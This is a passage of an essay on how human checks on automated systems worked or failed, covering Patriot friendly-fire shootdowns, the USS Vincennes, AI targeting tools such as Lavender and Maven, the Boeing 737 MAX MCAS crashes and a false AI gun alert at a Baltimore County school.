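The crew's one check added little. The Patriot computer had already counted the missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so when the crew interrogated the track and got no reply, they mostly confirmed evidence already used to label it. An independent check would have required other evidence, such as the air traffic picture, which they did not have.

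### What the crew could have done in a minute

The crew could have waited, and the board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had no way of knowing this, and waiting could have killed them if the system's original classification had been right. They could also have radioed the neighbouring battery, though an answer to a relayed question might not have come in time.

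All four parts of framing pushed the crew towards firing. The label was "anti-radiation missile" rather than "unidentified object on a steep path". The evidence was a flight path and a missing reply. With no quick way to get a second opinion, the crew could only fire or risk their lives. The default came from their training, which taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training also focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms.

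Automation bias doesn't describe this error well, because the crew had almost no contrary evidence to check. The people who wrote the classification criteria, designed the training and sent the battery into action without its communications equipment had far longer to consider the risk than the minute the crew had.

Those people could also have worked out how likely a false alarm was. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war and only nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the software mislabelled only one flight in 20,000, it would classify 99.995% of flights correctly but still mistake two aircraft for missiles, compared with nine real missiles.

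Patriot crews fired on two friendly aircraft and nine enemy missiles, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements. All nine missiles were ballistic, so the crews apparently never fired at a real anti-radiation missile during the campaign, and the only time they acted on that label, it was wrong. The crew that fired on the Tornado could not have known this in the first days of the war.

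### The second look that fired a missile

A Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in early April 2003, killing its pilot, after commanders had tried to add a human check. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is the fullest account. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's internal work on operator vigilance after the incidents. The essay presents his own views, not an official finding.

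In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

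The commanders had changed the default without making this obvious to the officer giving the orders. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, an order to get ready caused them to fire. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the officer had causal power but lacked epistemic access to what the order would do.

Accounts differ on who was at fault. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the officer because it believed the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and argues that in both incidents the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

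A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft do not fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army became very confident in the system.

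### How far the Army expected crews to trust the system

The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol in 2003 as "largely automatic" and found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". It thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and it also blamed poor identification friend or foe (IFF) performance and weak links between air defence systems. The board was advisory, so its conclusions are not necessarily the Pentagon's position.

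In the same report, the board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and the board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. A procedure that made crews hesitate over every alert might have saved the two aircraft but let a missile through.

After the second incident, the Air Force went to the opposite extreme and forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, no more missiles came. Hawley accepts that near-autonomous operation is necessary against a large salvo, which would overwhelm human operators, but he objects to using it when the sky is full of friendly aircraft and the crew has learned only "rote drills".

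US military systems of this kind must operate under "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined this requirement and that officials treat it as met when there is little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army changed its training after 2003 and now teaches crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

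### Correct data on the USS Vincennes

Accurate sensor data does not necessarily prevent a mistaken shootdown. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner bound for Dubai, killing all 290 people on board, although the ship's sensors had tracked it correctly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes the official findings and reviews by two senior officers who disagreed on one important point.

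The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both military and civilian traffic. The captain decided to fire seven minutes after the crew first detected the aircraft and about four minutes after he learned it might be a threat. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and wrote the first review, estimated that the captain effectively had less than a minute to decide.

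In this case, a human operator supplied the label, announcing an F-14 after seeing a single IFF reply with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal never appeared again, and it may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, but nobody else in the control room challenged the F-14 label.

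A crew member tracking aircraft then began to report that the contact was descending and accelerating towards the ship, although his console would have shown it climbing steadily. The captain's main adviser on air threats had the altitude on a console in front of him, but passed the report on without looking. He later explained that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Three others also believed the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently, and adding reviewers does little if each relies on the last.

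A Navy medical team offered "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure what is happening may reject or misperceive information that does not fit. The pilots who "remembered" signs of a fire in the simulator made a similar error, except that a computer had given them the false expectation. An expectation can also protect people, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a warning of American missiles in 1983.

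The two reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one fact would have settled the matter, since the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered repeated warnings and was low enough to attack. Both concluded that the captain had acted reasonably on the information he had.

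The system displayed the correct altitude, but not where the captain was looking during the gun battle. The large screens that he and his senior officers used could not show altitude live, so he had to rely on others to report it. Crowe recommended adding an indication of whether a contact was climbing or descending.

Some later accounts credit the ship's Aegis combat system with the right answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. This conflicts with Crowe's review, which explains that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify a type of aircraft. Training the crew to trust the system more might have helped if they had overruled a correct identification, but they had misread a number and needed to look at it again.

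### Software that proposes targets

Patriot and Aegis crews had to judge objects that seemed to be coming at them. Newer military software searches intelligence data and proposes people or buildings to attack. An officer reviewing a proposal may be in no immediate danger, but the software can produce so many that each gets very little time.

The best-known claim about rushed human review of machine-selected targets concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used to find suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person the system marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed this account, describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and saying that analysts had to examine each target independently.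 Neither the anonymous testimony nor the military's description of its own procedures proves how long the reviews took.

Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect", but they too rely on journalism, a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024. They interpret the way Israel used Lavender as reflecting the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept.

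Both explanations could be true, and the second would not make the human check more effective. Suppose reviewers catch half of all wrong names. If commanders accept a list that is 90% accurate, 100 of every 1,000 names are wrong, and 50 of those remain after review. If they accept a list that is 70% accurate, 150 wrong names remain. By accepting a less accurate list, commanders can therefore do more harm than a hurried reviewer can undo, even if each review takes several minutes.

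More recently, the US military has used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite research on an American unit that, using Maven, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite a March 2026 Bloomberg report that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the war against Iran. Information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

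These reports support the claim that such software makes targeting much faster. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each is responsible for about a hundred times as much output, so either the software does most of the checking or each target gets far less human attention. Speed and staffing figures cannot show which has happened. Finding out would require data on how many proposed targets officers rejected and how many of their approvals and rejections were wrong.

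### Who defers to AI when identifying aircraft

Experiments can measure wrong approvals directly, though under much less stressful conditions. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. Participants practised without a time limit, then had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten images with some features hidden. After answering, most saw a randomly right or wrong recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

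People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after seeing its advice. The table gives the estimated chance of switching at three points on each scale.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants reached the top of the knowledge scale by answering both knowledge questions correctly. Switching was also not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

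Participants switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined shorter deadlines with better-hidden features, so the experiment can't show whether time pressure makes people defer more.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages are low partly because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

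They suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The two surveys took place three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The cadets had also scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the public. The statistical adjustment accounts for that difference, but people who are good at a task may resist bad advice for reasons unrelated to lessons about AI.

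Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make undue distrust of AI far more common than undue trust. That figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, these should make up about half of the easier trials with AI advice, or roughly 260 for the cadets. They report 516, which is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice. They therefore seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and to have counted these as rejected advice because the cadet did not change the answer.

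The low rate at which cadets followed wrong advice is more credible, but it probably understates the risk in a missile battery or a targeting cell. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and the analysis covers only images in which they could verify the answer themselves. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the system's conclusion first and had almost nothing to check it against.

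## The Boeing 737 MAX and the pilot as safeguard

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system acted first and the pilots were there to stop it if it went wrong, whereas a Patriot crew had to decide whether to let a system act. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that the pilots would step in almost at once. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each crash began with one faulty sensor.

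### How one sensor caused two kinds of trouble

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they push the nose up when it is already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. A sensor on each side of the nose measures this angle. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and no longer produces enough lift.

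*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the original design of MCAS. The system could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up. If the reading from one sensor then passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with a trim switch on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switch.

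Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs the flight second by second.

During take-off, the false reading made the captain's control column shake, which warns of an imminent stall. The aircraft's computers also use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, so the captain's displays showed lower values than the first officer's, and messages alerted the crew to the disagreement. The captain called for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed. About a minute later, the flaps finished retracting. MCAS, which could act only with the flaps retracted, then pushed the nose down for ten seconds.

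By then the crew had identified their problem as unreliable airspeed. This was correct but incomplete, and the checklist for unreliable airspeed does not stop the stabiliser from moving. The pilots in the engine-fire simulator could check one false message against several sound instruments, whereas the Lion Air crew had several warnings, all caused by a fault that none of the warnings indicated.

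The design that regulators approved included an alert on every MAX that would have shown the Lion Air pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. By mistake, the software showed the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered this after the MAX entered service, decided that it was not a safety issue and left the correction for the next software update.

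Pilots had memorised what to do about a runaway stabiliser. They hold the control column firmly, switch off the autopilot and flip two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. Then they trim by turning a wheel by hand. But they had no training on MCAS, and according to Euronews's (2019) summary of KNKT's findings, nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when it malfunctioned.

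### The assumption about pilots

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the control column, and follow the memorised procedure. The NTSB does not give the assumed response time in seconds. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, which covers a 2020 investigation by a House of Representatives committee, puts it at about four seconds.

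The fault's severity rating depended on this assumption. Boeing rated it "major", meaning it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. A "catastrophic" failure is one that prevents a safe landing, and under FAA guidance the chance of one must be one in a billion or less. A system that relied on a single sensor probably could not have met that standard. The single sensor was acceptable only because the pilots were expected to step in.

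Boeing's pilots tried the fault in a simulator, but the engineers reproduced only the stabiliser movement, without the shaking column or the disagreement messages. According to KNKT, the pilots also let MCAS run to its limit and beyond before they recovered. Such a test can show that the aircraft remains controllable, but not how long a surprised crew needs to work out what is wrong. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the hazard rating stayed the same.

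Boeing already had evidence that pilots could be slower. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and concluded that the condition could be "catastrophic", according to House committee findings reported by Fortune (2020). Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* adds that Boeing did not change the design or the training in response. One slow reaction is weak evidence about the average pilot, but a test pilot is probably better prepared for a fault than an airline crew.

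The extra seconds matter because the stabiliser keeps moving. On flight 610, the first activation moved it 2.3 units on the cockpit's trim scale in about ten seconds. At that rate, a pilot who reacts after four seconds has about 0.9 units to undo, while one who reacts after ten has all 2.3.

According to DW, KNKT told the victims' families that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". So the error was not Boeing's alone, and other manufacturers that followed the same guidelines may have made it too.

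### Flight 610

The Lion Air crew first trimmed against MCAS about 11 seconds after it began to act, close to the test pilot's time, but they were much quicker after that. In the last five minutes before the captain handed over the controls, MCAS activated 21 times, and the crew reversed it after about four seconds on average, based on the times in KNKT's report. They met the four-second assumption if it means the time to press the trim switch. But they never used the cutout switches, so MCAS activated again each time.

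Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS stopped whenever the captain trimmed and resumed some seconds later, so the movement was intermittent. A pilot who had never heard of MCAS may have seen this as a nuisance that the trim switch could deal with.

Meanwhile the first officer was looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. He found the right page more than three and a half minutes after the captain's first request, and then read from it while answering air traffic control.

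The crew had already stopped MCAS once without knowing it. The captain had the flaps lowered just after the first activation, and MCAS can't act with the flaps down. About two minutes later the flaps began to retract again, with no discussion of it on the voice recorder, and MCAS activated again as soon as they were fully up. If the pilots had known that MCAS can't act with the flaps down, they would have had a reason to leave them there.

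About ten minutes into the flight, the captain asked the first officer to take over. The captain had often held the trim switch for six or seven seconds at a time, but the first officer mostly pressed it for only a second or two. In less than a minute the stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3, and the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds in tests, and only for a short time with both hands. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

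### The flight of 28 October

The night before, the same aircraft had landed safely in Jakarta after flying from Denpasar with a different crew and the same false reading. An off-duty first officer, qualified on the MAX, was in the cockpit's spare seat.

The captain handed the controls to the first officer early on, compared his own instruments with the others and concluded that his were wrong. He went through the steps for unreliable airspeed and looked down to get the handbook. The off-duty pilot then told him the aircraft was diving. The captain ordered the first officer to trim the nose up, and noticed that the stabiliser moved back by itself a few seconds after each correction. After the third time, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided this was a runaway stabiliser and flipped the cutout switches.

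A few minutes later he switched the motor back on. The nose-down movement returned almost immediately, which confirmed his diagnosis, so he cut the motor out again and left it off.

Accounts differ on how much credit the third pilot deserves. Unnamed sources in a Bloomberg story published by the South China Morning Post, *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Boeing 737 MAX 8*, say that he diagnosed the problem and told the crew how to disable the system. In KNKT's account, he gave the warning and the captain worked out the rest. *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (Swaragita, 2019) reports that KNKT's investigators had interviewed the third pilot, so KNKT's account is probably more reliable.

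On either account, he could watch where the aircraft was going because he was neither flying it nor reading a checklist. The next morning, one pilot was flying and the other was reading a checklist, so nobody was free to watch. His warning was also an independent check, since he based it on the aircraft's path and not on the airspeed messages.

The two flights are nearly a controlled comparison, but they differed in other ways. The captain on the first flight had handed over the controls, which left him free to notice the pattern too. The engineer had also told him that the left sensor had just been replaced.

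The second crew also started with less information than they could have had. The first captain entered the two disagreement messages and a warning light in the maintenance log, but not the shaking column, the runaway stabiliser or the cutout switches. He reported separately, in a safety report, that the trim was running in the wrong direction. The airline's safety department acknowledged that report at about 8.30 a.m., two hours after flight 610 had crashed.

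Even the successful crew took far longer than Boeing had assumed. After the warning that the plane was diving, the captain radioed that he had an instrument failure. More than two minutes later, he used the cutout switches.

### A crew that found the right switches

In November 2018 the FAA ordered an addition to the MAX flight manual. The new text described how a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and instructed pilots to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. This information had been available for four months when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019.

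The left sensor on that flight read about 59 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about three seconds later. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and used them. They had diagnosed the problem correctly, after fewer activations than the crew of 28 October needed.

But the stabiliser was still tilted nose-down, and the switches that disconnected MCAS also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The crew found that the remaining control, the hand wheel, did not work. They had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. Data from the last half-minute suggest they turned the electric trim back on and used it briefly. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the aircraft pitched into the ground with 157 people on board.

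The Lion Air crew didn't know they needed to use the switch that would have saved them. The Ethiopian crew knew to use it, but by the time they did, it was no longer enough.

### How much the crews contributed

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) identifies repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause. According to Flightradar24, the report concentrates solely on these commands. The Ethiopian bureau left out the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. In them, it criticised the investigation for paying too little attention to human performance. A month later, the NTSB (2023) also objected to several specific findings. The French investigation bureau published separate comments too.

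Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation concluded that pilot performance played a greater role than the design. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, former NTSB member John Lauber argues that leaving out the other factors means missing safety lessons, including why the crew "failed to take meaningful action".

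Critics of the crews have a case. The cutout switches work whatever is moving the stabiliser, and the crew of 28 October used them without having heard of MCAS. KNKT found that the first officer on flight 610 was unfamiliar with the checklist he needed, a weakness already recorded in his training. The Ethiopian crew apparently turned the electric trim back on, contrary to the revised manual.

Still, a safety case has to hold for the crews that airlines actually employ, and blaming the pilots does not fix it. The NTSB found that all three crews responded differently and none responded as Boeing had assumed. If 99 crews in 100 behaved as assumed, three exceptions in a row would be a one-in-a-million event. That calculation overstates the evidence against the assumption, because investigators study crashes and might never have heard of a crew that fixed the fault within seconds. But the assumption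 would be plausible only if many such successes had gone unnoticed.

The NTSB criticised the assumption and also wanted a closer look at the pilots. The two are compatible, because investigators can't tell designers what to expect from future crews unless they ask why past crews acted as they did.

### What regulators changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every warning that a fault could set off, and other manufacturers to do the same wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, to develop reliable methods of testing such assumptions, and to write those methods into its rules. Finally, it called for design standards for cockpit systems that show crews which action to take first, and for such systems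 to be compulsory. A joint FAA and industry study had already found in 2002 that methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020 after a redesign and with mandatory simulator training. The new software leaves a slow or confused crew much less to correct. According to Boeing, MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

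The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 barred the FAA, from the end of 2022, from certifying new airliners unless their alerting systems help crews decide what to do first. Congress then exempted designs already under review, including two more versions of the MAX, and instead required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stall warning.

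In 2024 the FAA revised its rules on system safety assessments to state explicitly that no single failure may have catastrophic results. Engineers still have to judge which failures would be catastrophic, and their judgment can depend on how quickly they expect a pilot to respond.

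## A school gun alert in Baltimore County and gunshot sensors in Chicago

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, human reviewers caught an automated system's error, but a student was still harmed. On 20 October 2025 a camera system flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen as having a gun when he was holding a bag of crisps. Trained staff reviewed and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Seventeen minutes later, police arrived, pointed guns at Allen and handcuffed him.

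### From 7:04 to 7:23 p.m.

The alert came from Omnilert, a company whose software searches images from existing security cameras for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), every school in the county has had the system since spring 2024.

Two groups of people are supposed to check an alert before anyone calls the police. Omnilert's monitoring staff look first. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, they verified this image and forwarded it "within seconds". Trained staff in the school system's safety department then either validate the alert and notify the police or cancel it, in which case nobody should do anything further. Other administrators receive both alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

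Omnilert's alert went out at 7:04 p.m. Between 7:05 and 7:06, three people reviewed and cancelled it: the school system's executive director of school safety, its safety manager and a county police officer who works with the schools. The students later sued. According to the summary of their complaint in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026), the three recognised the object as a bag of crisps, and the original recipients automatically got a cancellation notice.

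At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. According to the complaint, the principal sent a screenshot of Allen, the resource officer forwarded it, and police dispatched cars at 7:21. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Police ordered Allen and three friends to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun.

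The students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026, and no court has ruled on its allegations. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that the alert was cancelled after the search, which conflicts with the school system's timeline and Omnilert's account.

### Fifteen recipients

An investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, published in November 2025, found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police, according to The Baltimore Banner. The safety staff's cancellation settled only whether they themselves would call the police. The other recipients still had the picture on their phones and could still call. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the reviewers had causal power over only one of the several routes to the police that the alert had opened.

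The principal received the alert as a text message, followed the link to a video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspectors thought someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had already cleared the school grounds.

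If the complaint is right that the principal opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, both messages were probably on the phone by then. The principal would have had to go back and look for the cancellation after opening the alert, and nothing on the enlarged image gave a reason to do so.

The principal examined the evidence closely, but it was the same evidence that had misled the software and Omnilert's staff. The principal needed to know the safety staff's decision, which zooming in could not reveal.

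The table sets out what each person had to go on.

| Who | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | The image the software had flagged | Verified it and forwarded it within seconds |
| The three reviewers | The image, a short video and the camera's location | Cancelled the alert by 7:06 |
| Principal | The alert, and a cancellation that the principal had not noticed | Reported the alert at 7:17 |
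| School resource officer | The principal's report and, according to the complaint, a screenshot | Called the precinct |
| Other police recipients | The alert and, according to the complaint, the cancellation | Apparently did not contact the responding officers |
| Responding officers | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon and, according to the complaint, the picture | Began arriving at 7:23, many with guns drawn |

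The alert was described with more certainty as it moved along this chain, although the evidence had not changed. The software had found an object that resembled a gun, but the officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, says the principal's message cautioned that the object "might not" be a weapon; if so, that caution was lost within six minutes.

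### Where the cancellation had to arrive

The cancellation had to reach someone who was about to pass the alert on if it was to keep the police away. The principal was the first such person, and there were 11 minutes to do it. A separate text message was a poor way to reach someone who was looking at the video. If the link had opened a page marked "cancelled", the principal would have learned of the decision while deciding what to do.

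The resource officer or the police dispatcher could have stopped the alert by asking whether the safety department had validated it. Police colleagues already knew the answer, because ten people in the department had received the alert and a sergeant had helped to cancel it about 15 minutes before the dispatch. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, asks in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* why none of the other police recipients told the responding officers. They probably thought the matter was closed and did not know that anyone was sending cars.

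After 7:21, the cancellation could have helped only if it was radioed to the officers. The complaint alleges that the responding officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns. It is hard to know whether looking at it would have changed their minds. Omnilert's spokesperson said most people would see a gun in it even if they knew the truth. Allen, who was shown the picture by police, said it looked like a bag of crisps. Omnilert has declined to release the picture, citing its privacy policy.

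The inspectors thought the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved, and WMAR-2 News reports that they considered this potentially dangerous. A cancellation therefore becomes harder to deliver just as it becomes more urgent. The principal only needed to read a message, but by 7:23 someone would have had to find the right officers and persuade them to disregard a report of an armed person.

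Time pressure may help explain why Omnilert's monitoring staff, who took only seconds, passed the image on, but it doesn't explain the call to the police well. The safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes. The principal reported it to the resource officer 13 minutes after Omnilert sent it, which was enough time to phone the safety department. The principal did try to contact safety staff, but it is unclear whether this was before or after the report. Still, someone who believes there is a gun outside a school will feel that every minute counts, and calling the police while in doubt is a defensible choice.

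### How rarely an alert needed police

Staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and the inspectors found that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports this as 99% of alerts being false positives, and the lawsuit makes a similar claim. But an alert can have a sensible cause without requiring a police response, such as a realistic toy gun or the pistol of an officer who belongs there. For the person who receives an alert, though, the 1% figure is more useful.

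According to the complaint, this alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. The rating probably reflects how closely the object resembled the guns the software learned from. That may differ greatly from the chance that the object was a gun, which also depends on how rare guns are at a school. Suppose that for every person who carries a gun past the cameras, 200 others carry something that looks a bit like one. Software that flags every gun and half of the other objects would raise 100 false alerts for each real one. Just under 1% of its alerts would involve a gun, however high their confidence ratings.

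Frequent false alerts also give people more chances to act on an alert after it has been cancelled. Engel puts the number of false positives in the county at 12 a day. If each goes to 12 people besides the three reviewers, recipients have about 52,000 chances a year to miss a cancellation and call the police. Even if they made this mistake only once in 50,000 times, police would respond to a cancelled alert about once a year. Alert fatigue might lead most recipients to ignore the messages, but a single recipient who misses a cancellation could still call the police.

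Omnilert argues that doubtful cases should go to people because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. That is a good reason to show doubtful images to reviewers, but a weaker reason to send them to everyone else before the reviewers have decided. A low threshold also doesn't guarantee that the software will find a gun. ArcaMax notes that an Omnilert system failed to detect the weapon used in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025.

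### Training and the proposed remedies

School officials told the inspectors that principals and assistant principals had received in-person training before the alert system went live. The officials provided no attendance logs, so the inspectors could not verify this. The inspectors also found that the school system had held only a few meetings on the alerts and had given no individual training.

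The school system's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by contacting the resource officer. She then corrected this, saying that administrators should work directly with central security staff. She got the protocol wrong while answering reporters, so a principal could also get it wrong while looking at a possible gun on the screen.

The inspectors recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so everyone sees an alert in the same format, and that school executives and police train on the protocol twice a year. The school system agreed to adopt the recommendations and had already retrained administrators and police partners that November.

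Fewer recipients and a shared app should help more than training, because training has to work for every recipient on every alert. The school system could go further and notify other staff only after the reviewers had validated an alert. On the inspectors' figures, that would remove about 99% of the messages. But it would also delay warnings of real threats. The review at Kenwood took up to two minutes, time a principal could use to lock the doors if a gunman were outside. A message that updates itself to show a cancellation would avoid this delay, but recipients could still act before the update.

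### Did the system work?

Myriam Rogers, the school system's superintendent at the time, said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to signal an alert and have people look at it. Omnilert first said that its system had "operated as designed". After the inspectors published their findings, the school system said that the findings affirmed its own review.

This is accurate if "the system" means the software and its designated reviewers. But parents presumably care whether police point guns at a child because of a mistake, and by that measure the arrangement failed. It also fails Gaube and colleagues' test, which judges oversight by how far it reduces harm. Omnilert came closer to this view in its response to the lawsuit, when it said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". In October 2025, keeping an alert canceled depended on every recipient noticing a text message.

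The question of bias is harder to settle. The inspectors had received complaints that the software targeted students of colour, but they found no bias. They said the software does not consider race or gender and had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the crisp bag itself. Allen and his three friends are Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part.

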